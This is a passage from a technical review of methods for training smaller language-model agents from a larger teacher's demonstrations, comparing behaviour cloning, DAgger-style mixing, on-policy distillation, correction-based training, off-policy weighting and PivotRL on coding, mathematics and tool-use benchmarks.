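| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 cloned | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 cloned | 40.0% |
| Corrected and cloned, without masking the student's steps | 31.8% |
| Corrected and cloned, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

The gap between 36.0% and 39.0% is 15 issues out of 500. Each rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But the model that scored 39.0% was trained on about a third fewer trajectories. It also solved 23 more issues than a model trained on 2,000 cloned trajectories, a set of nearly equal size to its own. Corrections also beat cloning for the 7-billion-parameter student.

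The result without masking is harder to attribute to chance. Those attempts had passed the tests and contained the same corrections, but almost all the benefit disappeared when the student also learned to repeat its own steps. Training the 32-billion-parameter model only on its own successful attempts made it considerably worse. The smaller student was less sensitive to this training, and masking made no difference to its results. Training the larger model on states it had reached itself helped only when the steps it copied were better than its own.

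It is less clear that the corrections taught the student to escape from loops. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed attempts. Their percentages imply that about 40 attempts ended stuck in a loop before training, and about 28 after training on either 3,000 cloned trajectories or the equal mixture. Cloning alone therefore reduced looping as much as the mixture did, so reduced looping does not explain the mixture's extra successes.

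The timing of the takeover doesn't explain much either. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of early, middle and late takeovers, the student solved 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the issues, respectively. They conclude that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight issues.

### Mixing student and teacher step by step

Li and colleagues followed DAgger more closely. Before each step, a random draw determined whether the teacher or the student acted. The teacher's chance of acting was 100% in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the other three. In each round, they collected 512 attempts and kept those that ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch passed the tests.

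They also tried a version in which the student acts first and the teacher finishes, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the teacher also labels the states in the student's part. The two students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved the following shares of 466 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO, on a smaller set of issues | 11.6% | 8.2% |
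| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO was trained on 293 issues, while the other methods used 2,338, and it followed a different schedule. The students also initially solved only about one issue in ten, so many groups of eight attempts probably contained no success and provided no training signal.

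SFT and DAgger differ in more than the states they train on. The SFT student had 684 test-passing trajectories, whereas five rounds of DAgger produced up to 2,560 attempts, so the DAgger student saw more varied training data. On-policy distillation is a better comparison because it used the same number of attempts and the same training settings as DAgger. DAgger still scored 3.9 points higher than distillation with the 4-billion-parameter student and 3.6 points higher with the larger one. These differences are less than twice their standard error, though they agree in direction. They also can't be attributed to the states alone, because DAgger trains on the teacher's steps and distillation trains on the student's.

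Much of the gain from SFT came from the 4-billion-parameter student submitting patches more often. It submitted a patch in 52.1% of attempts before SFT and 97.6% after, but the share of submitted patches that solved the issue rose only from about 21% to 23%. With DAgger-style mixing, the student submitted about as often as it did after SFT, and 28% of its patches solved the issue. The untrained student may have submitted mainly on easy issues, which would hide some of the benefit of SFT, but this cannot explain the gap between SFT and DAgger.

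The training states were still quite different from those the student meets in use, because the teacher took at least 60% of the steps on average. Even in the last three rounds, the chance that the student would take any given ten steps in a row was 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. The student therefore trained on many recoveries from small slips and almost none from a detour as long as the one in the YAML example. This student did better than the version with long student openings, which suggests that small slips are more useful to learn from, or that the teacher gives better answers when it has less to repair.

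### Grading the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only computes the probability it would have given each token. Each token's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes that token less likely in that state. If the student's probability is 0.3 and the teacher's is 0.6, the score is +0.7 and training makes the token more likely. Thinking Machines compares this with process reward modelling because both methods score the student's intermediate work, though on-policy distillation scores it against the teacher's own behaviour.

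The company illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A larger teacher, which could solve the problem, gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from that reasoning. Similarly, a coding agent that has chosen the wrong file could get good scores for a tidy edit to it. The score measures whether the teacher would have written the same thing in that state, even if the agent can no longer succeed from there.

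On-policy distillation takes much less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 developers, in which 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%, while 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. In its replication, Thinking Machines started from a model that scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 problems and reached 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, although it extrapolated the SFT figure. Distillation saves computation because it scores every token, needs only one pass of the large model over each text, and can use unfinished attempts. An agent must also run commands in a real environment, which these mathematical examples don't include.

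A weak student gets less from on-policy distillation because the teacher can score only what the student writes, so a useful command that the student never tries gets no score. Thinking Machines therefore starts with SFT, which can introduce new behaviour, and distils afterwards. Li and colleagues saw the same difficulty with agents. After about 3,000 training samples, their 4-billion-parameter student solved 13% of a 100-issue subset of SWE-bench Verified with on-policy distillation and 20% with DAgger-style mixing. The distilled student had spent much of its early training on unproductive attempts.

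Thinking Machines describes the score as "unhackable", since a student that matches the teacher everywhere really does behave like the teacher. But a student can get worse on the way there. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that an idealised step of this kind of training can lower the student's reward even when the teacher is better. Their example has one excellent action, one mediocre and one bad, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The following probabilities show the effect:

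| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Student before the update | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0.41 |
| Student after the update | 4% | 67% | 29% | 0.37 |

The update moves the student's log-probabilities a tenth of the way to the teacher's and rescales the result. The teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the student picks it less often. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, because the student already gave it a higher probability than the excellent one. With enough capacity, the student would eventually match the teacher, but a small model may never do so. Training on actions sampled from the teacher, as DAgger does, avoids the problem in this idealised setting. A small enough step then moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's, which raises the student's average reward.

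Agrawal and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of scoring each token without considering what follows. An early choice may score well with the teacher and still lead to states where the student does badly. In a two-step example, training on these local scores yields an average reward of 1/3, while training that passes later disagreement back to the earlier choice yields 2/5. Thinking Machines tried giving weight to later tokens and found no improvement in practice, so how much this flaw matters probably depends on the task.

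### When the teacher is off course too

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a teacher model could finish a student's competition mathematics solutions after they were cut off partway. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 60.99% of the problems from scratch but only 28.91% when continuing from the first half of a student's attempt.

| Share of the student's attempt kept | Original teacher | Teacher after adaptation |
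|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The student in this test solved 12.5% of the problems. Its success rate would be roughly the same if it resumed its own half-finished attempts, since pausing and resuming changes little. The teacher's lead over the student therefore shrank from 48 points at the start of an attempt to 10 near the end. The teacher should likewise keep most of its 61% when it resumes its own work, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If it does, the student's text, and not just the length of the history, is the likely cause of the teacher's decline. The success rate of a second teacher, with 7 billion parameters, fell less, from 46.6% to 37.1% at the halfway point.

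Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation trains the teacher before the student. The teacher practises finishing the student's attempts and is rewarded for correct final answers. The student then learns from the adapted teacher through ordinary on-policy distillation. Adaptation made Qwen3-4B somewhat worse at solving problems from scratch, but its student averaged 35.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.5% with the unadapted teacher. Giving the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on fresh problems brought the student to only 32.0%. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, plain distillation raised the student's score only from 29.6% to 30.2%, while adaptation raised it to 33.2%. A third teacher-student pair gained 0.8 points, which is too small a difference to be reliable without repeated runs.

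These were written solutions, with no environment to respond to them. The evidence on agents is less direct. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tracked the teacher's perplexity, which measures how unlikely the student's text is under the teacher's probabilities. Perplexity rose from one step to the next within an attempt, and a hundred more training updates barely lowered it. They take this as a sign that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. High perplexity could also mean that a confident teacher is correctly assigning low probability to bad steps, so it can't show whether the teacher's guidance is good.

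The coding experiments suggest that a strong teacher can often recover from a student's poor start. On Lauffer and colleagues' main set of issues, 62.3% of attempts passed the tests when Claude took over from the student, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. However, Claude had already solved all of those issues at least once, so a poor start may still have caused some of its attempts to fail.

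*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off as a two-sided shift. Training states should resemble those the student will meet, which favours using the student's own attempts, but the teacher should also give good advice in them, which favours using the teacher's. The method reuses the teacher's histories and focuses on early steps, where the two models have had less chance to diverge.

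Guided-OPD, a method from Li, Zheng and colleagues, starts with the teacher taking every step and lowers its share to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the student acts alone. The method uses the ordinary distillation score on the student's steps, and on the teacher's steps it trains the student to cover the full range of actions the teacher might take. On a household simulation, a set of science tasks and a shopping site, success rates for students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters averaged 25.5% higher in relative terms than with plain on-policy distillation. The smallest student gained the most, at 32.8%, which fits the idea that weak students take the teacher furthest from situations it handles well.

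Other methods keep the student's attempts but use the teacher's signal selectively. *SOD* (2026), a method for small tool-using agents, argues that a series of wrong tool calls makes the teacher's predictions increasingly unreliable. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) decides at each step whether to apply the teacher's signal and how strongly. Selective use protects the student from bad guidance but provides less teaching in the states where the student most needs help.

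### Correcting the first mistake

A teacher can also intervene at the point where the history first goes wrong. *From Correction to Mastery* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called *SCoRe*, in which the student first attempts a whole task. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistaken step and replaces only that one. The student then resumes from the corrected step, and the teacher intervenes again if necessary, up to five times. Most tasks need a single correction. If the student eventually succeeds, the whole trajectory becomes training data, including the student's own steps.

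Lyu and colleagues compared cloning with training on a mixture of full demonstrations and corrected attempts, using mathematical and factual questions that required a code interpreter or a search engine. With a 72-billion-parameter teacher and the same number of training problems, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 42.5 after cloning and 45.8 after training on the mixture. A round of reinforcement learning raised the latter score to 50.8, close to the teacher's 51.7.

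The student in *SCoRe* benefited from copying its own steps, which had ruined Lauffer and colleagues' larger coding agent. A likely explanation is that the student's steps were better. *SCoRe* replaces the mistakes it finds, while a coding attempt that the teacher rescued could contain 29 steps of aimless reading. The tasks in *SCoRe* were also much shorter, with a limit of eight steps.

However, replacing the mistake removes it from the history, so the student learns what to do at that point but never sees what to do after getting it wrong. Lyu and colleagues' proof that errors grow only linearly assumes that the student already has a low error rate in its own states, which the training doesn't guarantee. *PivotOPD* (2026) traces failed attempts to an early pivotal mistake and finds that a few steps of guidance afterwards can often still rescue the task. Its teacher therefore supplies the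 step that would have avoided the mistake and, separately, recovery steps for the states that follow it. This raised one student's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2%.

The reinforcement-learning stage of *SCoRe* allows a rare comparison between changing the states and changing the training signal. Each practice attempt begins just before the student's original error instead of at the start of the task. A failed attempt still earns partial credit if it matches the teacher's correction, and a smaller amount if it only avoids the original error. The average score fell from 50.8 to 48.4 without these starting points and to 49.7 without the partial credit. The choice of states seems to have mattered more, but some of the benchmarks contain only a few dozen problems, so the 1.3-point difference between the two results is uncertain.

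### Imitation in better states

Training a student to imitate the teacher in states the student itself reaches gives it examples it would otherwise lack. In coding, this has improved results by roughly three to four percentage points over cloning or distillation. It also makes the student's performance less dependent on the teacher's. In a small experiment, Nie deliberately over-trained a teacher until it solved only 42.0% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but a student that learned from the teacher's continuations of the student's own text solved 46.6%. A version that used only the teacher's next-token probabilities fell to 4.0%.

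Both methods still use the teacher's behaviour as the standard, however, and neither independently evaluates whether a step was good. DAgger copies the teacher's wasted steps along with its good ones, just as cloning does, and the distillation score can reflect mere differences in style.

Lauffer and colleagues removed repetitive attempts from their data with a crude filter, which rejected any attempt that took the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 consecutive commands to read files. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, the filter removed only 45 attempts (3.6% of the data), and all 45 had passed the tests. Leaving them in lowered the student's success rate from 40.0% to 36.4%, a loss about as large as the gain from adding corrections.

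Imitation may also limit how far a student can surpass a good teacher. On Lyu and colleagues' longer web-research tasks, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 22.8 after cloning and 25.4 after training on corrections, while its teacher scored 27.3. The student surpassed the teacher only after reinforcement learning that rewarded results, when it scored 30.5.

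## What scoring fixed demonstrations can and cannot change

Teacher corrections and new attempts by the student both need a running environment. A developer who has only a file of demonstrations can still score the recorded steps and train more on the high-scoring ones. We can see how much of online reinforcement learning this reproduces by rewriting the policy gradient, which averages over the student's states and steps, as an average over the teacher's.

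### The policy gradient on the teacher's data

Written out as a sum over states and steps, the policy gradient is

```
∇J(θ) = Σ d_π(s) π(a|s) A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)
```

The demonstrations contain state s followed by step a with frequency d_T(s) π_T(a|s). Multiplying and dividing each term by that frequency gives

```
∇J(θ) = E[ A(s,a) · π(a|s)/π_T(a|s) · d_π(s)/d_T(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) ],
        with s from d_T and a from π_T
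```

*Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) derived this form for reinforcement learning from recorded data. The weight on each demonstrated step is the product of the advantage, the ratio of action probabilities and the ratio of state frequencies. Behaviour cloning sets this product to 1. Suppose the teacher runs a failing test before editing, and this step has an advantage of 0.2. If the student reaches that state half as often as the teacher, and takes the step half as often once there, the correct weight is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

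A step scorer can supply the advantage, and the developer can compute the action ratio from the two models' probabilities if the teacher's are available. The developer can also compute the state ratio for a recorded history. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a language model writes text, the state ratio is the product of the action ratios at all earlier positions. The same is true of an agent whose state is its full history, because the environment responds to both models with the same probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. If the student is 90% as likely as the teacher to take each of 50 recorded steps, it reaches the end of that history 0.9^50 times as often, or about once for every 200 times the teacher does.

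But like the state weights in ALICE, this ratio can't help in states the teacher never visits, where d_T(s) is zero. A language-model teacher gives almost any text some probability, so d_T(s) may be tiny rather than zero, but a few thousand demonstrations still won't include those states.

Liu and colleagues treat such states as failures. Their method trains the policy in a modified version of the task, where any state or action outside the data leads to a dead end with no reward. The policy's value in this version is never higher than its true value, so the estimate is cautious. The method can teach a policy to stay within the data, but not what to do outside them. In simulations of pole balancing and HIV treatment, using the state ratio within the data helped it find better policies than a method that corrected only for action probabilities.

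For long outputs, the state ratio is hard to use even where data exist, because it is the product of many token ratios. Cai and colleagues calculate its variance by assuming that the logs of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed. If these logs have a standard deviation of 0.1 (a typical difference of about 10% per token), the variance of the state ratio is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000. The average weight is still 1, but nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are very large.

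Their remedy is to take the t-th root of the product at position t. This kept training stable and raised competition mathematics scores by up to 48% relative to GRPO, but the correction is no longer exact. In the 50-step example, the root is 0.9, so a history that the student would reach 200 times less often than the teacher keeps 90% of its weight. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, keeps the product but stops it at the current token. This correction is unbiased and has less variance than the ratio for the whole output, although the product still grows with position.

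Many methods use only the action ratio. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the error this causes:

```
error ≤ A_max · T² · κ
```

A_max is the largest possible advantage, T is the number of tokens and κ is the average, over positions, of the largest KL divergence between the two policies. If A_max is 1 and T is 1,000, the bound is below 1 only when κ is less than one in a million. Hu and colleagues discard any trajectory on which the student's token probabilities have changed too much on average. Their thresholds of 0.001 to 0.01 are far too loose for the bound to guarantee anything, but accuracy kept improving in the run that used this rule and levelled off after about 4,000 updates without it. The data in these experiments came from the student itself, about four to eight updates earlier, whereas a separate teacher differs from the student much more.

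### A task with one wrong turn

A small example shows how the missing states can lower a student's success rate. The student has to choose one turn. The correct turn always leads to success, and the teacher always takes it. The student takes the wrong turn 10% of the time, which puts it in a state that no demonstration contains, and it recovers from there 20% of the time. Its success rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%.

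| Student | Wrong turns | Recovery | Success on one choice | Success on ten such choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 92% | 43% |
| Half as many wrong turns | 5% | 20% | 96% | 66% |
| Better recovery | 10% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Weighting the demonstrations can reduce wrong turns, because the data include the state where the student makes the choice. To reach 99% this way, training would have to cut wrong turns from 10% to 1.25%. Weighting the demonstrations cannot train recovery directly.

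A perfect step scorer would not change this. The right turn raises the chance of success from 92% to 100%, so its advantage is 0.08. After a wrong turn, a step that recovers raises the chance from 20% to 100%, so its advantage is 0.8. The scorer could calculate both numbers, but only the right turn appears in the data. The cautious method of Liu and colleagues would estimate the student's success rate at 90%, because it counts every wrong turn as a failure. That estimate would stay at 90% however good the student became at recovering.

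A few examples of recovery would make a large difference. If the teacher took the wrong turn in 1% of 1,000 demonstrations and then recovered, the state ratio would be 0.1/0.01 = 10, and each of the ten recoveries would count ten times. Spencer and colleagues described this middle regime, in which the teacher occasionally visits every state the student will reach.

The example also assumes that the student learns what to do in each state separately. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training in one can change its behaviour in another. An agent that has learned from demonstrations to reread error messages may also do so after a mistake that no demonstration contains. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found a clear case of such transfer in mathematics. They trained models with reinforcement learning only on problems that included the beginning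 of a correct solution, and the models also improved on the same problems without that help. Weighted demonstrations could therefore improve recovery indirectly, but we can't tell from the data whether they have.

### Filtering trajectories and weighting steps

The simplest score for a demonstration is a pass or fail for the whole trajectory. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that dropping the failures is the same as weighting each trajectory by its reward. Developers still filter demonstrations this way at the start of agent training. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the student first learned from 3,000 trajectories by the model Kimi-K2.6, each with a reward above 0.9, and then trained with reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks.

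Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why filtering often works well. When rewards are sparse, SFT on successful trajectories maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound follows from the fact that any positive number x is at least 1 + log x. Applied to the ratio of the student's and teacher's probabilities for a whole trajectory τ, this gives

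```
J(θ) ≥ E[ R(τ) · (1 + log(π(τ)/π_T(τ))) ],   with τ from the teacher
```

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the log-probability of the successful demonstrations, which SFT on filtered data increases. The two sides can be close when the student and teacher give similar probabilities to the same trajectories, but the gap grows as the student changes. The bound also leaves out successes that the teacher never demonstrates. In the one-turn task, the bound is 1 + log 0.9, or about 89.5%. Better recovery would raise the true success rate from 92% to 99% without changing the bound.

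Filtering also removes any record of what to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that, without failures in the data, training keeps the student close to the policy that produced it, which limits progress until developers collect new attempts. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), which trains advertising agents, adds that SFT can't directly reward successful behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can, provided the student sometimes finds that behaviour by itself. The paper's formula for the ideal result is

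```
new probability of τ ∝ probability after SFT × exp(R(τ)/β)
```

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the SFT policy. Suppose a student uses a certain strategy in 10% of its attempts and succeeds only then. With β = 0.5, the strategy's share would rise to about 45%, whether or not the teacher ever used it. *CUA-Master* (2026) combines the two methods for agents that operate computers. It fine-tunes in several rounds, adding newly verified trajectories each time, and then uses online reinforcement learning to get past the plateau.

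Weights can also vary within a trajectory. Qin and Springenberg tighten their bound by giving more weight to demonstrations the student has come to prefer. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes this weight as the student's probability of each demonstrated token divided by a reference model's, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference probability is 0.2 and the student's is 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, but the 2025 paper reports 17.64% for the same method in its own experiments, so the higher score can't be credited to the weighting alone.

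Dynamic fine-tuning, from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, uses the student's own probability as the weight:

```
loss for one token = − π(a|s) · log π(a|s),   with the first π(a|s) held fixed
```

This is the action ratio for a teacher that always makes the demonstrated choice, so π_T is 1. Wu and colleagues derive a weight for the whole output, then apply it token by token because the full product is numerically unstable. Applying it token by token drops the state ratio from the three-factor formula.

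The change takes one line of code. Wu and colleagues tested it on mathematics by training five models on 100,000 worked solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning. The gains were much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose average rose from 1.2 to 3.2 with SFT and to 4.7 with dynamic fine-tuning. On one set of olympiad problems, SFT lowered the Qwen model's score from 15.9 to 12.6, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1.

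These tasks each required a single written solution, so they provide little evidence about drift over an agent's steps. The weighting may also work less well for agents. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 45 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.02. This helps keep the student from overfitting to unusual wording, but it also means the student learns very little from a useful command that it would rarely generate. A reliable step score could restore some of that weight, though only for commands the teacher recorded.

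### Sampling the student's own steps

The scores can also cover the student's own mistakes if the student proposes a next step in each recorded state. In the one-turn task, the student would sometimes propose the wrong turn and receive a low score for it, which can't happen when the data contain only the teacher's steps.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each demonstration into steps. At each step, the student sees the teacher's earlier steps, writes its own reasoning and proposes an action. The reward is the similarity between the text of the student's action and the teacher's, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the format is wrong. The reasoning is not scored, so the student can reach the same action in its own way. Actions that partly match the teacher's still provide a training signal when no attempt solves the whole problem.

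On 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, SFT on the full demonstrations lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 24.6 to 16.6. Reinforcement learning on final answers instead gave 24.5, and the step-by-step method gave 27.6. Comparing the student's work with the teacher's helped less when the student wrote a complete solution first, giving a score of 25.9.

Deng and colleagues also turned 5,000 coding trajectories into about 134,000 single-step exercises. The resulting agent solved 8.6% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.2% for an SFT agent built from the same base model. The SFT agent had trained on different demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

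*DeepTool* (2026) trains a tool-using model in a similar way and says that the teacher's history stops errors from propagating. This is true during training, because every step starts from a correct history, but the model's own errors still carry forward when it is used.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter for agents that operate phone apps. It compared several methods on the same demonstrations. One used reinforcement learning and gave the student the teacher's history before each step. Another, called semi-online, kept the student's own reasoning and actions in the history. If the student's action matched the teacher's, the program showed it the next recorded screenshot. If not, the program could substitute the teacher's action and continue.

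| Training | Correct single steps (AndroidControl-High) | Completed tasks (AndroidWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 14.9% |
| SFT | 56.1% | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, teacher's history | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, student's own history | 66.8% | 30.4% |

Reinforcement learning from the teacher's history made single steps more accurate than SFT did, but barely helped the agent complete whole tasks. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern across models. Single-step accuracy explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld scores, while scores on a test that kept each model's own history explained 93%.

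The student's own history probably accounts for much, but not necessarily all, of the difference between 15.7% and 30.4%. The semi-online method also gave each step credit for the correct steps that followed, and it did worst when Lu and colleagues removed that credit. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the gap is about 17 tasks.

The semi-online states combine the student's text with screenshots that all come from the teacher's run. The student therefore adapts to its own reasoning but never sees the screen that a wrong tap would have opened. The text alone makes a considerable difference. When the program added another model's reasoning to a corrected step, the final agent completed 24.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 31.4% when the student wrote the reasoning and 34.0% when the step had none.

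### PivotRL

*PivotRL* (2026), a method from NVIDIA, is the most developed attempt to get the benefits of online reinforcement learning from recorded agent demonstrations. Its first, simple version picked a random turn from a demonstration, had the student propose several actions there, and rewarded only exact copies of the teacher's action. On τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers, this version scored 57.34, lower than the 58.44 achieved by SFT on the same data.

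*PivotRL* traces the failure to two causes. First, as in GRPO, a turn provides no training signal when the student's proposals all succeed or all fail, which happened at 71% of randomly chosen turns. Second, exact matching counts a good search query as a failure if its wording differs from the teacher's.

The full method therefore selects turns before training. A frozen copy of the starting model proposes several actions at each recorded turn, and a verifier scores them. The method keeps the turns, called pivots, where the results are mixed and the average score is below a set limit, which removes the easier turns. The paper also proves that, in an idealised setting, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the proposals succeed and about 0.1 when 1% do.

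During training, the verifier accepts any action that would do the same job as the teacher's. For terminal commands, it combines a format check, text similarity and a language model's judgement of whether the two commands are interchangeable. For coding, it checks only that the student chose the same tool as the teacher.

Selecting turns and using flexible rewards together raised the τ²-Bench score to 63.81. With flexible rewards but random turns, the score was 59.68, so turn selection added about four points and flexible rewards about two. There was no run with selected turns and exact matching, which might have given a different estimate of how much each change contributed.

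*PivotRL* trained a separate copy of a 30-billion-parameter model for each of four kinds of task, using the same prompts and demonstrations for both methods:

| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.35 | 58.44 | 63.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 19.07 | 37.40 | 32.67 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.42 | 13.75 | 20.00 |
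| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.50 | 1.50 | 11.30 |

PivotRL improved on the starting model by an average of 14.11 points, compared with 9.94 for SFT, but SFT did better on software repair by nearly five points. This is likely because of PivotRL's coding verifier. If the teacher edits a file, any edit by the student earns the full reward, even if it changes the wrong file or contains broken code. SFT also trains on the content of the edit. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with PivotRL doing better on the command line, where its verifier checked the command itself.

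The largest difference was in performance outside the training tasks. On eight such benchmarks, including mathematics, science and translation, scores changed by an average of +0.21 points after PivotRL and −9.83 after SFT. (The introduction gives the SFT figure as −9.48, but −9.83 matches the detailed results and the 10.04-point gap in the abstract.) Most of the SFT loss came from a single run. After training on terminal commands, the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.04 to 21.56 with SFT, but only to 82.92 with PivotRL. Leaving out translation, that SFT run lost 29 points on average and the other three lost about 3.4, so the overall average of about ten points overstates the loss from a typical SFT run.

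The paper's theory suggests why PivotRL forgets less. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal update raises the total probability of acceptable actions without changing their relative probabilities. For example, if two acceptable commands start at 15% and 5%, the update with a penalty strength of 1 raises them to about 30% and 10%. SFT would raise the probability of whichever command the teacher used and lower that of the other.

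SFT and PivotRL used the same teacher states, so training in the student's own states can't explain PivotRL's advantage. Reinforcement learning often preserves other skills better than SFT does, and here PivotRL kept that benefit without full attempts at the task. The benefit may come from the student's own actions, the flexible rewards or the penalty, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

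PivotRL also needed less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning on complete attempts. To reach 32.67% on SWE-bench Verified, PivotRL needed about 133,000 turns and ordinary reinforcement learning about 542,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning took about 5.5 times as long on the same number of computing nodes. PivotRL's count excludes the turns used to select its training states. The comparison also stops below the 37.40% that SFT reached on PivotRL's own data, so it doesn't show which kind of reinforcement learning would do better with more training.

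NVIDIA used PivotRL in one stage of training its Nemotron-3-Super model. The model's SWE-bench Verified score rose from 12.87 to 61.33 during that stage, but the stage also included other kinds of reinforcement learning, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of PivotRL alone.

Throughout training, PivotRL takes its states from the teacher's recorded histories. The student proposes an action, the verifier scores it, and the program moves on to another recorded history. If a coding agent proposes an edit where the teacher ran a search, it gets no reward, but it never has to work with the code that the edit would have broken. In the one-turn task, PivotRL could make the wrong turn rarer, but it would never train the student to recover from it.

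### Continuing from a recorded history

The student can reach new states if it carries on after its first action. Setlur and colleagues let the student do this in PrefixRL, a method designed for mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. They first collect one correct solution to each problem, mainly by sampling from the starting model until it succeeds. In training, the student receives the opening part of that solution, completes the rest itself, and gets a reward that depends on its final answer. It also practises on the original problems without the opening, which it is never trained to imitate.

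A good opening makes success more likely, so more groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. PrefixRL used half the computation to reach the same training reward as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even counting what it took to find the correct solutions. It also worked when a Llama student was given openings from a Qwen model.

Changing the starting states could in principle change which policy is best, but Setlur and colleagues prove that it doesn't if the openings come from correct solutions that some policy available to the student could produce. That policy succeeds both from the openings and from the start, so succeeding from one doesn't conflict with succeeding from the other. This realizability condition is doubtful when the openings come from a much larger teacher.

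To resume an agent's recorded attempt, the program must restore more than the text. For the coding agent, it must also return the files and running processes to their state at that point. The student must then finish the task in a live environment, which brings back much of the work that fixed demonstrations avoid. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent trained in roughly this way. Its method, PIVOT-RL (separate from NVIDIA's despite the name), keeps the completed part of an attempt, trains the agent from the point where it needs an important correction, and mixes in full tasks without hints.

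The starting point determines which mistakes the student can learn from. In the one-turn task, if the recorded history stops before the choice, the student would reach the unfamiliar state in about 100 of 1,000 attempts, and would recover and earn a reward in about 20 of those. Training could then make recovery more likely. If the history already includes the teacher's right turn, the student never reaches that state.

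## Step scores estimated from later success

PivotRL scores a student's step by whether it would do the same job as the teacher's. A process reward model can instead score a step by what tends to happen after it, which doesn't require a teacher's step for comparison. The model then predicts the Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the expected final result after taking step a in state s. Developers can't observe this value directly, so they have to estimate it from finished attempts.

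The simplest method is Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over random trials. A program returns the agent to the state just after the step, has it finish the task several times, and uses the share of successes as the score. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes this method for mathematical solutions, where returning to an earlier state only requires deleting some text. Restoring an earlier state can be harder with an agent, because it may also have changed files, opened programs or sent messages.

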